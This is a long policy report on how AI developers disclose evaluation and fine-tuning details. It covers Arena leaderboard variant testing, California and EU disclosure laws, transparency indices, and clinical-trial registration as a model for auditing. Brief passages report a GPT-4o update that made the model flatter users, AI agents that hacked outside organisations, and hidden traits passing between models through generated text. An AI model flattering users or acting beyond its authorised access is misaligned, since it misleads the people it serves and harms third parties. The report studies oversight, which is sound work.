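The rules have changed since then. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025 explicitly allowed all developers to test multiple variants and introduced a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 the site began marking a score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release.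 The mark stays until enough people have voted on the released model.

The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also at least partly addresses the Llama 4 problem. If a developer wants a score published while its model is available only on Arena, it must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version turns out to differ.

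Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit private tests, perhaps to three at a time for each developer. The current policy does neither. Arena will not stop testing a released model once it has started, and it publishes the result. But a developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any point, and the policy does not require anyone to disclose how many variants came before the winner. Readers can tell from the "preliminary" mark that a score may change, but not whether it was the best of two or the best of 50.

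Arena also has a commercial reason to keep developers happy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 the company's paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. A strict limit on private testing could cost the company money, though this doesn't show that money has influenced the rules.

### Scores missing from model reports

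Developers run many other tests themselves and publish the results in model cards, the documents that describe a model at its release. Selective reporting is harder to detect there because outsiders cannot see the tests a developer ran but left out.

A missing score may have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no results on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics test. The best models now do so well on these tests that the scores hardly distinguish them. But a developer might also omit a score because of cost or because it would look bad, and readers can't tell the reason from the gap in the table.

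Published scores can also be hard to reproduce. *GardenBench* (2026) cites outside researchers who measured 65.2% on MMLU where Google's Gemini paper had reported 71.8%, although both gave the model five worked examples. Differences in prompt wording could explain such a gap without any selection. When an AI judge scores the answers, the developer can choose the judge as well as the variant. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates that a developer who reported only the best of several variants would gain 56 points on an Arena-like scale with a single judging setup, but 32 points if the test averaged over several setups.

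A broader check, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), compared benchmarks where leading developers had published results with benchmarks where they had not. Models looked only slightly more capable on the first set, and the difference was not statistically significant, which is some evidence against widespread tuning for reported benchmarks. However, the analysis counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it, so it could easily miss a company that left out one model's bad result.

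To detect omissions, readers need a list of planned tests that predates the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which examines how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, suggests a similar measure. Developers would publicly register, in advance, an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk. The set would not bind developers' judgment, but readers could see if a result in the set was never reported.

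## AI disclosure laws in California and the European Union

AI developers have mostly been free to choose what they publish about fine-tuning, but laws in California and the European Union now limit that choice. The cases so far suggest checking whether these laws require disclosure of three facts: the instructions given to raters, the reward signals and their weights, and the number of variants a developer tried before choosing one. The laws do not require developers to include any of the three in a public filing. The EU also requires a confidential technical file, which should contain some information about what training rewarded, but only regulators can demand it.

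| Required disclosure | Who sees it | When it is due | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013: training data | The public | Before release or a substantial modification | No agency named; the state attorney general can sue | $2,500 per violation |
| California SB 53: transparency report | The public | At or before release | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
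| California SB 53: risks from internal use | The state's emergency services office | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act: summary of training content | The public | At release | AI Office, part of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Ready at release, then kept up to date | AI Office | As above |

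### California's training data law

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. *Civil Code section 3111*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the developer to post documentation about its training data on its own website before each release or substantial modification. The law treats fine-tuning as a form of training. A fine-tuned update counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes the system's functions or performance.

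The documentation must cover 12 items, which the law firm Goodwin lists in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Most concern where the data came from and who has rights over them: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also give the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection and first use, and whether it used synthetic data. Goodwin warns that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model for public use may also have to file.

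Three of the law's items could apply to preference training: the types of labels in the data, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and any cleaning or other changes. A developer could answer all three truthfully by writing that it had people compare answers to make the model more helpful and removed low-quality comparisons. A reader would know that preference training took place, but not what the developer told the raters to prefer. The law has no item for reward signals or discarded variants.

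If AB 2013 had been in force in April 2025, it would probably have covered the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI would have had to disclose in general terms that it trained on data from users, but not that it had started using thumbs-up ratings as a reward signal or how much weight it gave them.

### California's frontier model law

SB 53, which also took effect in January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

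A developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, with details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and publish a framework that explains how they manage such risks. The $1 million penalty applies only to these larger developers.

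None of this requires a developer to disclose rater instructions, reward signals or the number of variants. A company could comply while saying nothing about how it fine-tuned the model, unless its argument that the risk was acceptable relied on fine-tuning.

SB 53 could still help an auditor indirectly. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It also covers models used only inside the company, which AB 2013 does not. But companies send their summaries of internal risks to the emergency services office, not the public. The summaries would also probably omit a small training run like the one in which Google accidentally penalized a model's reasoning.

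### The EU's public summary and technical file

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the AI Office's template for the summary covers every stage from the first training on bulk text to fine-tuning and alignment. Open Future, which campaigns for public access to digital resources, wanted precise figures and complains that the template accepts broad ranges.

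The template is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others use their legal rights. Providers use it to list the web domains from which they collected the most material, name their web crawlers and give information on synthetic data. The information on synthetic data could be useful to an auditor, since a model can pass on hidden traits to another model trained on text it wrote. However, the template does not cover the instructions given to raters, the reward signals or the number of variants.

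The AI Act's technical documentation is the nearest thing to a fine-tuning record in current law. A provider must describe its training methods, its key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It must also explain how it obtained and selected its data. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must also describe any adaptations, such as alignment and fine-tuning. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

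A thorough answer about what a model optimises for would name the reward signals and their weights, but the wording of the Act does not clearly rule out saying only that training rewarded helpful, accurate and safe answers. Rater instructions might appear under design choices or data selection, but the Act does not require them by name. It also does not require providers to disclose the number of variants, so a provider could describe the released model in detail and leave out the 26 it had rejected.

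The provider keeps this file and hands it over only when the authorities ask. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which would give an outside auditor one way to use the information. Auditors who aren't appointed have no right to it.

### Filings under AB 2013

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted documentation under the California law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, a critique by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes OpenAI's as short and high-level, and Google's as a similarly brief statement that covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three.

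OpenAI's main description of its sources lists public data, data from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, and it also mentions synthetic data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes the document that accompanied GPT-5 in August 2025, which had already listed the other sources in nearly the same words. On this point, the law produced little new information beyond the mention of synthetic data.

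The filings contain a few remarks about fine-tuning. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that people who evaluate or train models supply some of the data, and Anthropic adds that it uses "post-training techniques" to reduce the personal information in its models' answers. Readers therefore learn one aim of Anthropic's fine-tuning, but not how the company trains for it or what else the training rewards.

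### EU summaries so far

The Commission had no power to enforce the EU requirement during its first year, and the largest developers did not publish summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an assessment of five summaries, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, and the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. As of March 2026, the researchers had found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI.

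The summary for Apertus, a model from the publicly minded Swiss AI Initiative, received the best marks. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about cost, but a weaker one to complaints about having to reveal secrets, because developers that already publish their data have little left to protect.

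Many summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers began. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the study's three authors work, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39. By 2 December, the lab's live tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

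The number of summaries doubled in four months, but the share of models with one did not improve. It was 39 of 59 (66%) in August and 80 of 126 (63%) in December. These percentages are rough because the lab's list of missing summaries is preliminary and one document can cover several models. In August, the lab also said it planned to start counting closely related models separately, which would lower the December percentage even if developers had behaved the same.

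Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for two related models, Sol and Terra. If those are versions of Luna, OpenAI may not need to write separate summaries for them. But the differences between related models can matter most to an auditor interested in fine-tuning. Google also uses one document for a family of models, even where AIAL thinks their training differed significantly.

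The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
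| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The low grades mostly reflect vague or missing answers. In August, no provider had named the specific websites it collected data from, although the template asks for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a step to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. Each provider posts its summaries on its own site, sometimes several links away from the model's other documents, and as a result the lab found some of them almost by accident.

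These grades measure compliance with the EU template and usefulness to people with rights in the data, so even an A+ does not mean an auditor could learn what the model's fine-tuning rewarded.

### The AI Office's first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

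Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission had contacted companies that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release.

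Companies are legally required to answer the Commission's requests. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for not responding. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order specific changes or, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, restrict access to the market. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it information about training that a provider left out of its documents.

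According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, not over their training disclosures. No fine for a missing or inadequate summary had been reported by early December. It is too early to tell whether the AI Office's requests improved what providers disclose. The 46 missing summaries were counted more than three months after the requests were sent.

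### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The laws cover only part of what developers could disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers much more, including computing, labour, testing and the effects of models on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

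Changes in method explain part of the fall in the average score. The researchers revised their indicators for the first time, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that all four scored in the bottom half. The published scores imply that these four averaged about 22. The 2025 average would have been about 49 without them, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Several companies from the 2024 edition are also absent, which makes the two averages even harder to compare.

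Scores for companies in both editions are a better guide. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The new indicators may explain the smaller losses, but some companies did become more secretive. Meta, for instance, published no technical report for Llama 4. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, but it did not in 2025.

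Unlike the California and EU laws, the Index asks directly about the people who produce training data. Twelve of its indicators concern how a company acquires data, including one on the instructions given to data workers. Others cover the main sources of human-written and synthetic data. In 2023 and 2024, the Index also asked companies to describe each stage of training and its objective, which is close to asking what the fine-tuning rewarded.

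An overall score is a poor measure of fine-tuning disclosure, since a company can offset undisclosed rater instructions with good marks on usage policies. IBM's 95, the highest score in the Index's history, is more informative because IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and to give auditors and other outside bodies access to them. So a commercial developer can make such disclosures, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value them more than ordinary users do.

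Releasing a model's weights does not solve the problem either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released theirs but averaged only 30 on the Index. Lambert observed that, as of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data. Neither competition nor the habits of open-source developers have made these data public, and the laws require at most a summary of them.

### Three gaps in disclosure rules

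Shen and colleagues argue that rules on training data tend to fail in three ways. Legislators ask for information that does not serve their stated purpose, nobody makes sure it is accurate, and the people who receive it cannot use it to change what developers do.

AB 2013's supporters hoped it would protect privacy, reduce bias and help consumers choose, but the disclosures it requires are poorly matched to these aims. For example, a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their data needs to be able to search the dataset, and a statement that the data include some personal information does not answer their question. Early versions of the bill required "a description" of the data. After industry objections, legislators reduced this to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a range.

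Data alone may also be the wrong thing to disclose. A developer can give some examples more weight than others during training, so the balance of a dataset doesn't determine whether the model is fair. The public filings don't have to cover this kind of algorithm design, but the EU's technical documentation must include training methods and design choices. Shen and colleagues overlook that documentation when they say that no transparency requirement covers such design. They also list the companies that supply and label data, the contracts with them, and the workers who do the labelling as possible disclosures, but identify no AI law that requires any of these.

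Their evidence on enforcement comes mainly from food labels, which campaigners often cite as a model for AI. In 1994, FDA sampling found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the agency later stopped random checks. Between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. An AI developer's claims are harder to check. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in a cereal, but nobody can reliably work out from a finished model how many examples it was trained on.

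AB 2013 does not specify who should check compliance. The attorney general can sue under California's general law on unfair competition, for up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each missing document as one violation, a company that filed nothing for ten models would owe at most $25,000, though courts have some discretion in counting violations. Under the EU rules, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million. Private parties can sue under California's unfair competition law only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect the penalty.

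Honest disclosure can cost a developer more than silence. A developer that admits using copyrighted books may face a lawsuit worth far more than $25,000. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because some companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. A developer that had broken this rule would be reluctant to name the source of its synthetic data.

The third gap is that consumers rarely understand long disclosures, and they may have no better product to switch to if every good model is trained in much the same way. Developers can also change what they disclose without changing how they train their models. When US law required food makers to declare sesame, more products began to list it, since over-reporting carried little risk. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by stating that its data "may include" everything.

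This last criticism applies less to a fine-tuning record, which is intended for trained auditors. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules for experts, such as researchers and journalists, who can interpret the information for everyone else. They also recommend a standard format, a common website and a single agency with enough staff. However, they wrote days after AB 2013 took effect and could not measure its results, so they relied on the text of the laws, the first filings and experience in other industries.

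### The trade-secret objection

Developers mainly object that disclosure would let competitors copy them. Goodwin compares the choice, cleaning and use of training data to a secret recipe, which companies develop through expensive experiments. A rival that knew which data to use, and in what proportions, could skip many of those experiments.

xAI, the developer of Grok, took this argument to court in December 2025. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that the state was taking its property without compensation and forcing it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution. It also argued that the law did not make clear how consumers would benefit, so that competitors would be the real beneficiaries.

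On 5 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). He accepted that xAI had a right to sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI appealed.

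xAI has meanwhile published summaries under the EU template for Grok 4.5 and a voice model. This makes it harder to believe that any summary at all would ruin the company. But the summaries earned grades of C and C+, and they may be harmless because they reveal so little.

Open Future replies that a properly completed EU summary would expose no real secrets. It argues that all the major developers start with more or less the same material, everything they can collect from the public internet, and that companies may simply be reluctant to admit this.

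That reply is persuasive for the first stage of training but much less so for fine-tuning, where developers differ more. Preference data are expensive to collect, and detailed rater instructions may reflect years of trial and error. If a developer published its reward signals and the weight given to each, competitors could copy them, and users could learn to exploit weaknesses in them. The trade-secret objection is therefore strongest for these details, which auditors need most.

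Trade secrecy is an objection to publication, but developers can disclose information to an auditor without making it public. Drug companies give the FDA trial data that their competitors never see, and the AI Act already requires officials to protect trade secrets in the technical file. SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets from its published documents, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as protecting the secrets allows, and keep the full version for five years.

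Confidential filing also has drawbacks. Officials may leak or lose the information, and the public has to trust that they read and understood it. Companies would have good reason to ask for strict security before handing over their reward models or preference data. The number of variants needs much less protection, because a competitor would gain almost nothing from learning that a developer had tried 27 versions of a model.

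## Which enforcement features worked, and whether they carry over to AI

Medical reformers wanted trial sponsors to register every trial, release the results, and report what they had planned to measure. These requirements take very different amounts of work to check. An editor can confirm in a minute that a trial has a registration number and was registered early enough. Software can search a registry for overdue results, though staff must then decide whether the law covers each trial. Comparing a paper with the trial's original plan took the COMPare team in Oxford between one and seven hours per trial, and editors still disputed some of the findings.

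The table lists seven features of enforcement, starting with those that have the strongest case for having helped.

| Feature | Aim it served | Best evidence | Design | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Trials on record | Registrations rose 73% in five months around the journals' 2005 deadline | Before-and-after count | Fairly sure, because new entries clustered at the deadline |
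| Notice to a named party | Results released | Ramachandran and colleagues: over 90% of 57 recipients of FDA letters supplied results. Maruani and colleagues: an email raised posting from 14% to 24% | Follow-up of selected recipients; one randomised trial of a milder message | Fairly sure that notices help, unsure how much |
| Complete record held by an outside authority | Reports that match plans | FDA reviews revealed that companies had hidden 22 of 74 antidepressant trials and recast 11 more as positive | Two accounts of the same trials compared | Very sure that it exposes misreporting, unsure that it prevents it |
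| Public ranking | Results released | Reporting in Europe rose from 50% to 84% in four and a half years | Before-and-after count, while regulators were also sending emails | Moderately sure that it helped |
| Filing before results | Reports that match plans | Late-registered trials had a suspicious surplus of barely significant results, and timely ones did not | Comparison of trials, partly within the same sponsor | Unsure |
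| Fines in law but unused | Results released | Bruckner: sponsors reported 58% of the first results due under the EU law that allows fines | Count without a fair comparison group | Fairly sure that they are not enough alone |
| Prompts to reviewers | Reports that match plans | Jones and colleagues: no sign of more matches. Speich and colleagues: reporting barely more complete | Three randomised trials | Fairly sure that reminders do little, less sure about registry data |

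Researchers have run randomised tests of only two of these seven features, prompts to reviewers and notices sent by email, which are a mild form of notice. They found small effects or none. The biggest effects come from studies without a comparison group, so the estimates may include changes that would have happened without the rule. This is a reason for caution about the top of the ranking, though it is hard to think of another trend that would have raised registrations by universities and similar bodies so steeply in five months.

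### Gates, notices and the cost of checking

The table suggests that gates got trials registered and notices got results reported, but little made the reports match the trials' plans. That is roughly right, with some qualifications.

Conditions of publication secured compliance only where somebody checked. *Surgical trials and trial registers* examined surgical trials in journals that required registration in their instructions to authors. About three-quarters of the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov were registered late, and the journals published them anyway. The journals did not ask for results in the registry, and only 7 of 59 trials had any there.

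Companies have also posted results for reasons other than notices. Zou and colleagues studied trials behind new neurological and psychiatric drugs. They found that companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials from before the 2007 US law applied, and for all 41 from afterwards. Results for 32 of the 41 were posted within 30 days of the drug's approval. By contrast, the FDA estimated in 2026 that almost 30% of all trials probably covered by the law still had no results posted. Companies may be more careful to post results when they are dealing with the FDA about a valuable product. But these drugs had all been approved, so their makers also had good news to report.

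Results can come late even for approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. On average, sponsors took longer than the one-year limit to post results, although the law permits some delays.

The National Institutes of Health could make reporting results a condition of further grants. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* describes a 2022 government audit, which found that the agency had not ensured that the trials it funded met the reporting rules. The agency has since sent more than 300 letters of potential noncompliance to institutions it funds. If it then withheld grants, researchers could study the effect of making a benefit conditional on reporting results, which journals never did.

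A posted result is useful only if someone reads it. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) summarises the study of Europe's new law and lists the ways sponsors fell short. Some redacted the data, and others uploaded a summary but described the results as still under analysis.

Few measures made reports match plans, but few people with power over authors tried to enforce a match. Journals could have refused papers with undisclosed changes to the primary outcome, but they published such papers, and the COMPare team's 58 letters led to one correction of a trial's outcomes. The evidence shows that complaints and reminders have little effect, but not what would happen if journals consistently refused these papers. The small trial at *BMJ Open*, in which authors received an expert's requests with the editor's decision, is one reason to think authors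 would respond.

Zou and colleagues compared trials behind FDA approvals before and after the 2007 law. Of the 29 earlier trials that were not positive, companies left 10 unpublished and published 7 with a misleading interpretation. They published all six of the later trials that were not positive, one with a misleading interpretation. With so few later trials, chance could explain the improvement (p is about 0.09 by Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small counts).

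The FDA's file alone cannot explain this change, because the agency held the plans and results in both periods. The file became useful to doctors when researchers compared it with the journals and published what they found.

Authorities enforced the rules they could check easily and mostly did not enforce the rest, so ease of checking may matter as much as the type of sanction. If the sanction matters most, AI reformers should look for someone who can refuse developers something they want. If ease of checking matters most, they should first make records easy to compare.

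### Reforms that arrived together

Several reforms overlapped in medicine, which makes it hard to say what any one of them achieved. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives some of the dates. ClinicalTrials.gov began accepting results in 2008, the year after the US law. That same year, the World Medical Association added a call for registration to the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of research ethics, and in 2013 it added one for reporting results. Detailed US regulations and a separate policy for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health followed in 2016, and both took effect in January 2017.

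On-time reporting in the United States rose from 13% in the 2015 count to 41% in the 2020 count. The regulations, the funder's policy and the Oxford tracker that names late sponsors all came between the two counts. All three probably helped, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

The main problem with the evidence on notices is how the FDA chose the recipients. It picked 57 trials out of thousands and left out federal agencies, which may have been slower to respond. But it also gives priority to repeat offenders, who ought to be harder to persuade.

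A rough calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. If the FDA wrote to the sponsors of all 3,000 or so overdue trials and results were then posted for 90% of them, the letters would produce results for about 2,300 more trials, assuming 14% would have posted anyway, as in the control group of Maruani and colleagues' trial. If the letters worked no better than the emails in that trial, they would produce results for only about 300 more.

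The letters also threatened fines. The FDA can now seek up to $14,724 per trial for each day of violation, but Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency rejected a petition to start imposing fines, citing its discretion. The threat may still have made recipients take the letters more seriously. But letters can apparently work without one, since Danish sponsors supplied most of their overdue results when their regulator had no power to fine them, though some also had technical help.

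Some of the praise for the European letters comes from organizations with a stake in them. RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* quotes the campaign group TranspariMED calling the regulators' efforts "remarkably successful". The EMA also regards its earlier measures as a success and is considering reusing them for trials under the new law. Reporting did rise steeply, but neither organization had a comparison group.

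### Objections to copying medicine

Machine learning researchers have debated whether to adopt prospective registration, which they call preregistration. The debate mostly concerns academic papers, but many of the arguments also apply to commercial models. In natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents both sides as a dialogue between two invented philosophers.

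A clinical trial has a natural deadline for registration, because researchers can register it before they assign the first patient to a treatment. Søgaard and colleagues see no such deadline in language research, where experiments are quick and most papers reuse existing datasets. A researcher can try several ideas, register the one that worked and present it as a prediction. In the dialogue, Hippocrates examines ten wounded soldiers before registering anything, then drops his hypothesis about the heart and registers only the one about the brain, which he already knows will succeed. An AI developer could likewise do hundreds of small training runs and then register only a hypothesis they had already confirmed.

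Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, suggest that researchers file twice. Before training, they would register the question, the data and the measure of success. After choosing a model, but before its final test, they would file the model's details, say whether they had already seen the test data, and list any changes of plan. They could experiment as much as they liked between the two filings.

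For a commercial model, the developer could make the second filing just before the tests used to decide whether to release it. This would partly answer another objection in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue, that registration would push researchers towards safe, predictable studies. But the developer would still have to report how many versions it had tried, since the details of the final version don't show that number.

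Updates are harder to handle because a developer may retrain a model many times after release, whereas a trial enrols its first patient only once. California's rule on training data applies to each "substantial modification", and the developer initially decides what counts as substantial. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, but the update made the model flatter its users. A rule that exempted minor updates from disclosure might not have covered it.

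A fine-tuned model also has no single primary outcome. People use the same model for homework, programming and medical questions, so no one measurement can serve as its main test. Even on a narrow task, the choice of measure can change the result a lot. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier study of how often people share social media posts. A model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because few posts are shared that often. When the task was to predict the number of shares from the same data, the model explained about 35% of the variation.

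A developer could instead name in advance a set of tests that would block a release if the model failed them. Outsiders could then see whether it had dropped one after a bad result. This would not help with a fault that nobody thought to test for, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that researchers can register a measure that poorly predicts how well a model works in practice. For AI, a faithful account of what the developer did may therefore be more useful than a promise about what it would measure.

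Good intentions do not ensure that people follow a registered plan. Hofman and colleagues asked six doctoral students to try their procedure on a survey about teenage depression. Five saw benefits in it. But when asked what they would do if the final test went badly, three described steps that would reuse the test data, which could inflate later scores. Two of those three also wanted to keep revising the registration. Six students are too few to estimate a rate, but they were volunteers with no commercial interest in the result.

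The objection with the most money at stake is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. A drug company can usually reveal what a trial will measure because its patent stops rivals from selling the drug. Reward signals and rater instructions have less protection, and a competitor could use them immediately. One of the students had a similar worry that others would copy their ideas. Hofman and colleagues point out that existing registration services can date a plan and keep it private until its author chooses to release it.

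Søgaard and colleagues note that private filing would no longer prevent two groups from doing the same study, but for auditing the more serious loss is that outsiders could not check the filings. In medicine, outsiders found most of the misreporting. The FDA's experience with antidepressants suggests that an authority holding a confidential file should be required to compare it with the developer's public statements and publish its conclusions.

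### What AI has in its favour

Fine-tuning software can record the data, settings and code as it runs, whereas trial staff have to type their registry entries by hand. A student in Hofman and colleagues' study proposed recording and dating each step of data preparation and training, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a researcher had kept to the plan. Hofman and colleagues also suggest storing the registration forms in the version control systems that programmers already use to track code changes.

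Checking what was registered against what was reported was the hardest check in medicine, but it could take less work for AI. A program could compare the reward weights a developer filed with those in the log of the final training run, and an expert would look only at the differences. In medicine, a person has to decide whether "pain at follow-up" in a paper means the same as "pain at 12 weeks" in the registry.

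Logs have limits as evidence. A developer controls its own systems and could alter or omit records, so someone outside the company would have to hold a dated copy. Honest searches can also miss records, as Anthropic's did when it overlooked a set of transcripts in its review of cybersecurity tests. A log of settings might not have exposed Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, since the settings may have looked correct.

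The small number of developers is a more straightforward advantage. The FDA has recently sent about 35 pre-notices a year, while about 3,000 trials are overdue. The AI Accountability Lab's list of models that seemed to lack an EU training summary had 46 entries in December 2026. At the FDA's pace, a regulator could send a notice about each model in 16 months, and it would finish much sooner if it sent each company one notice covering all its models.

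Even careful checking looks feasible with a small staff. The lab's tracker covered 126 models. If an expert needed 70 hours to check the record for each, ten times as long as the COMPare team spent on its slowest trials, the work would take about 8,800 hours, or a year for five people. If every model needed a new check each month, it would take about 60 people, so the staff required would depend largely on the rule for minor updates.

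The sceptics' reasoning also supports registration for the largest models. Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only where society can tolerate little risk. They think most language research can do without it, because mistakes do limited harm and other researchers can quickly repeat the work. They make a possible exception for the very expensive first stage of training large language models, which is hard to reproduce. Fine-tuning a leading commercial model is also hard to reproduce, because outsiders lack the data and often the weights, and hundreds of millions of people may use the model before anyone finds a fault.

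Hofman and colleagues, however, expect registration to help least where a model is in daily use and new data keep arriving, because poor performance will eventually show. GPT-4o's flattery came to light within days, but faults that users cannot see are less likely to.

### Who could hold a gate

AI developers can release a model without a journal's approval, or without publishing a paper at all, as Meta did with Llama 4. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that reviewers could reject a paper on a high-risk application if it tested a hypothesis its authors had not registered. That might work for academics, but it would not affect a company that doesn't publish a paper.

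A regulator is the most obvious alternative. The European Commission can already restrict a model's access to the market, but the AI Act lets a developer release a model first and hand over its technical file only if officials ask. A law could instead require a receipt for a completed filing before release. Officials could check the receipt as quickly as a journal editor checks a registration number. Like the registration number, the receipt would show only that a filing existed, so someone would still have to read the filing.

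Even without a new law, large buyers such as governments, hospitals and banks could refuse to buy models whose developers had not filed a record. The journals' rule worked partly because leading editors adopted it together, and buyers would probably have to act together too. IBM's high score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that some business customers may already value disclosure. But a buyers' rule would put little pressure on developers that earn their money from consumers.

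Cloud providers, which rent computers to many developers, could ask for proof of filing before a large training run. They would know about the run before a regulator or customer could, even if the developer never intended to sell the model. However, Google, Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models, so some of the customers they checked would be competitors. They should therefore see only the receipt, not the filing itself. Developers with their own data centres would not face this check.

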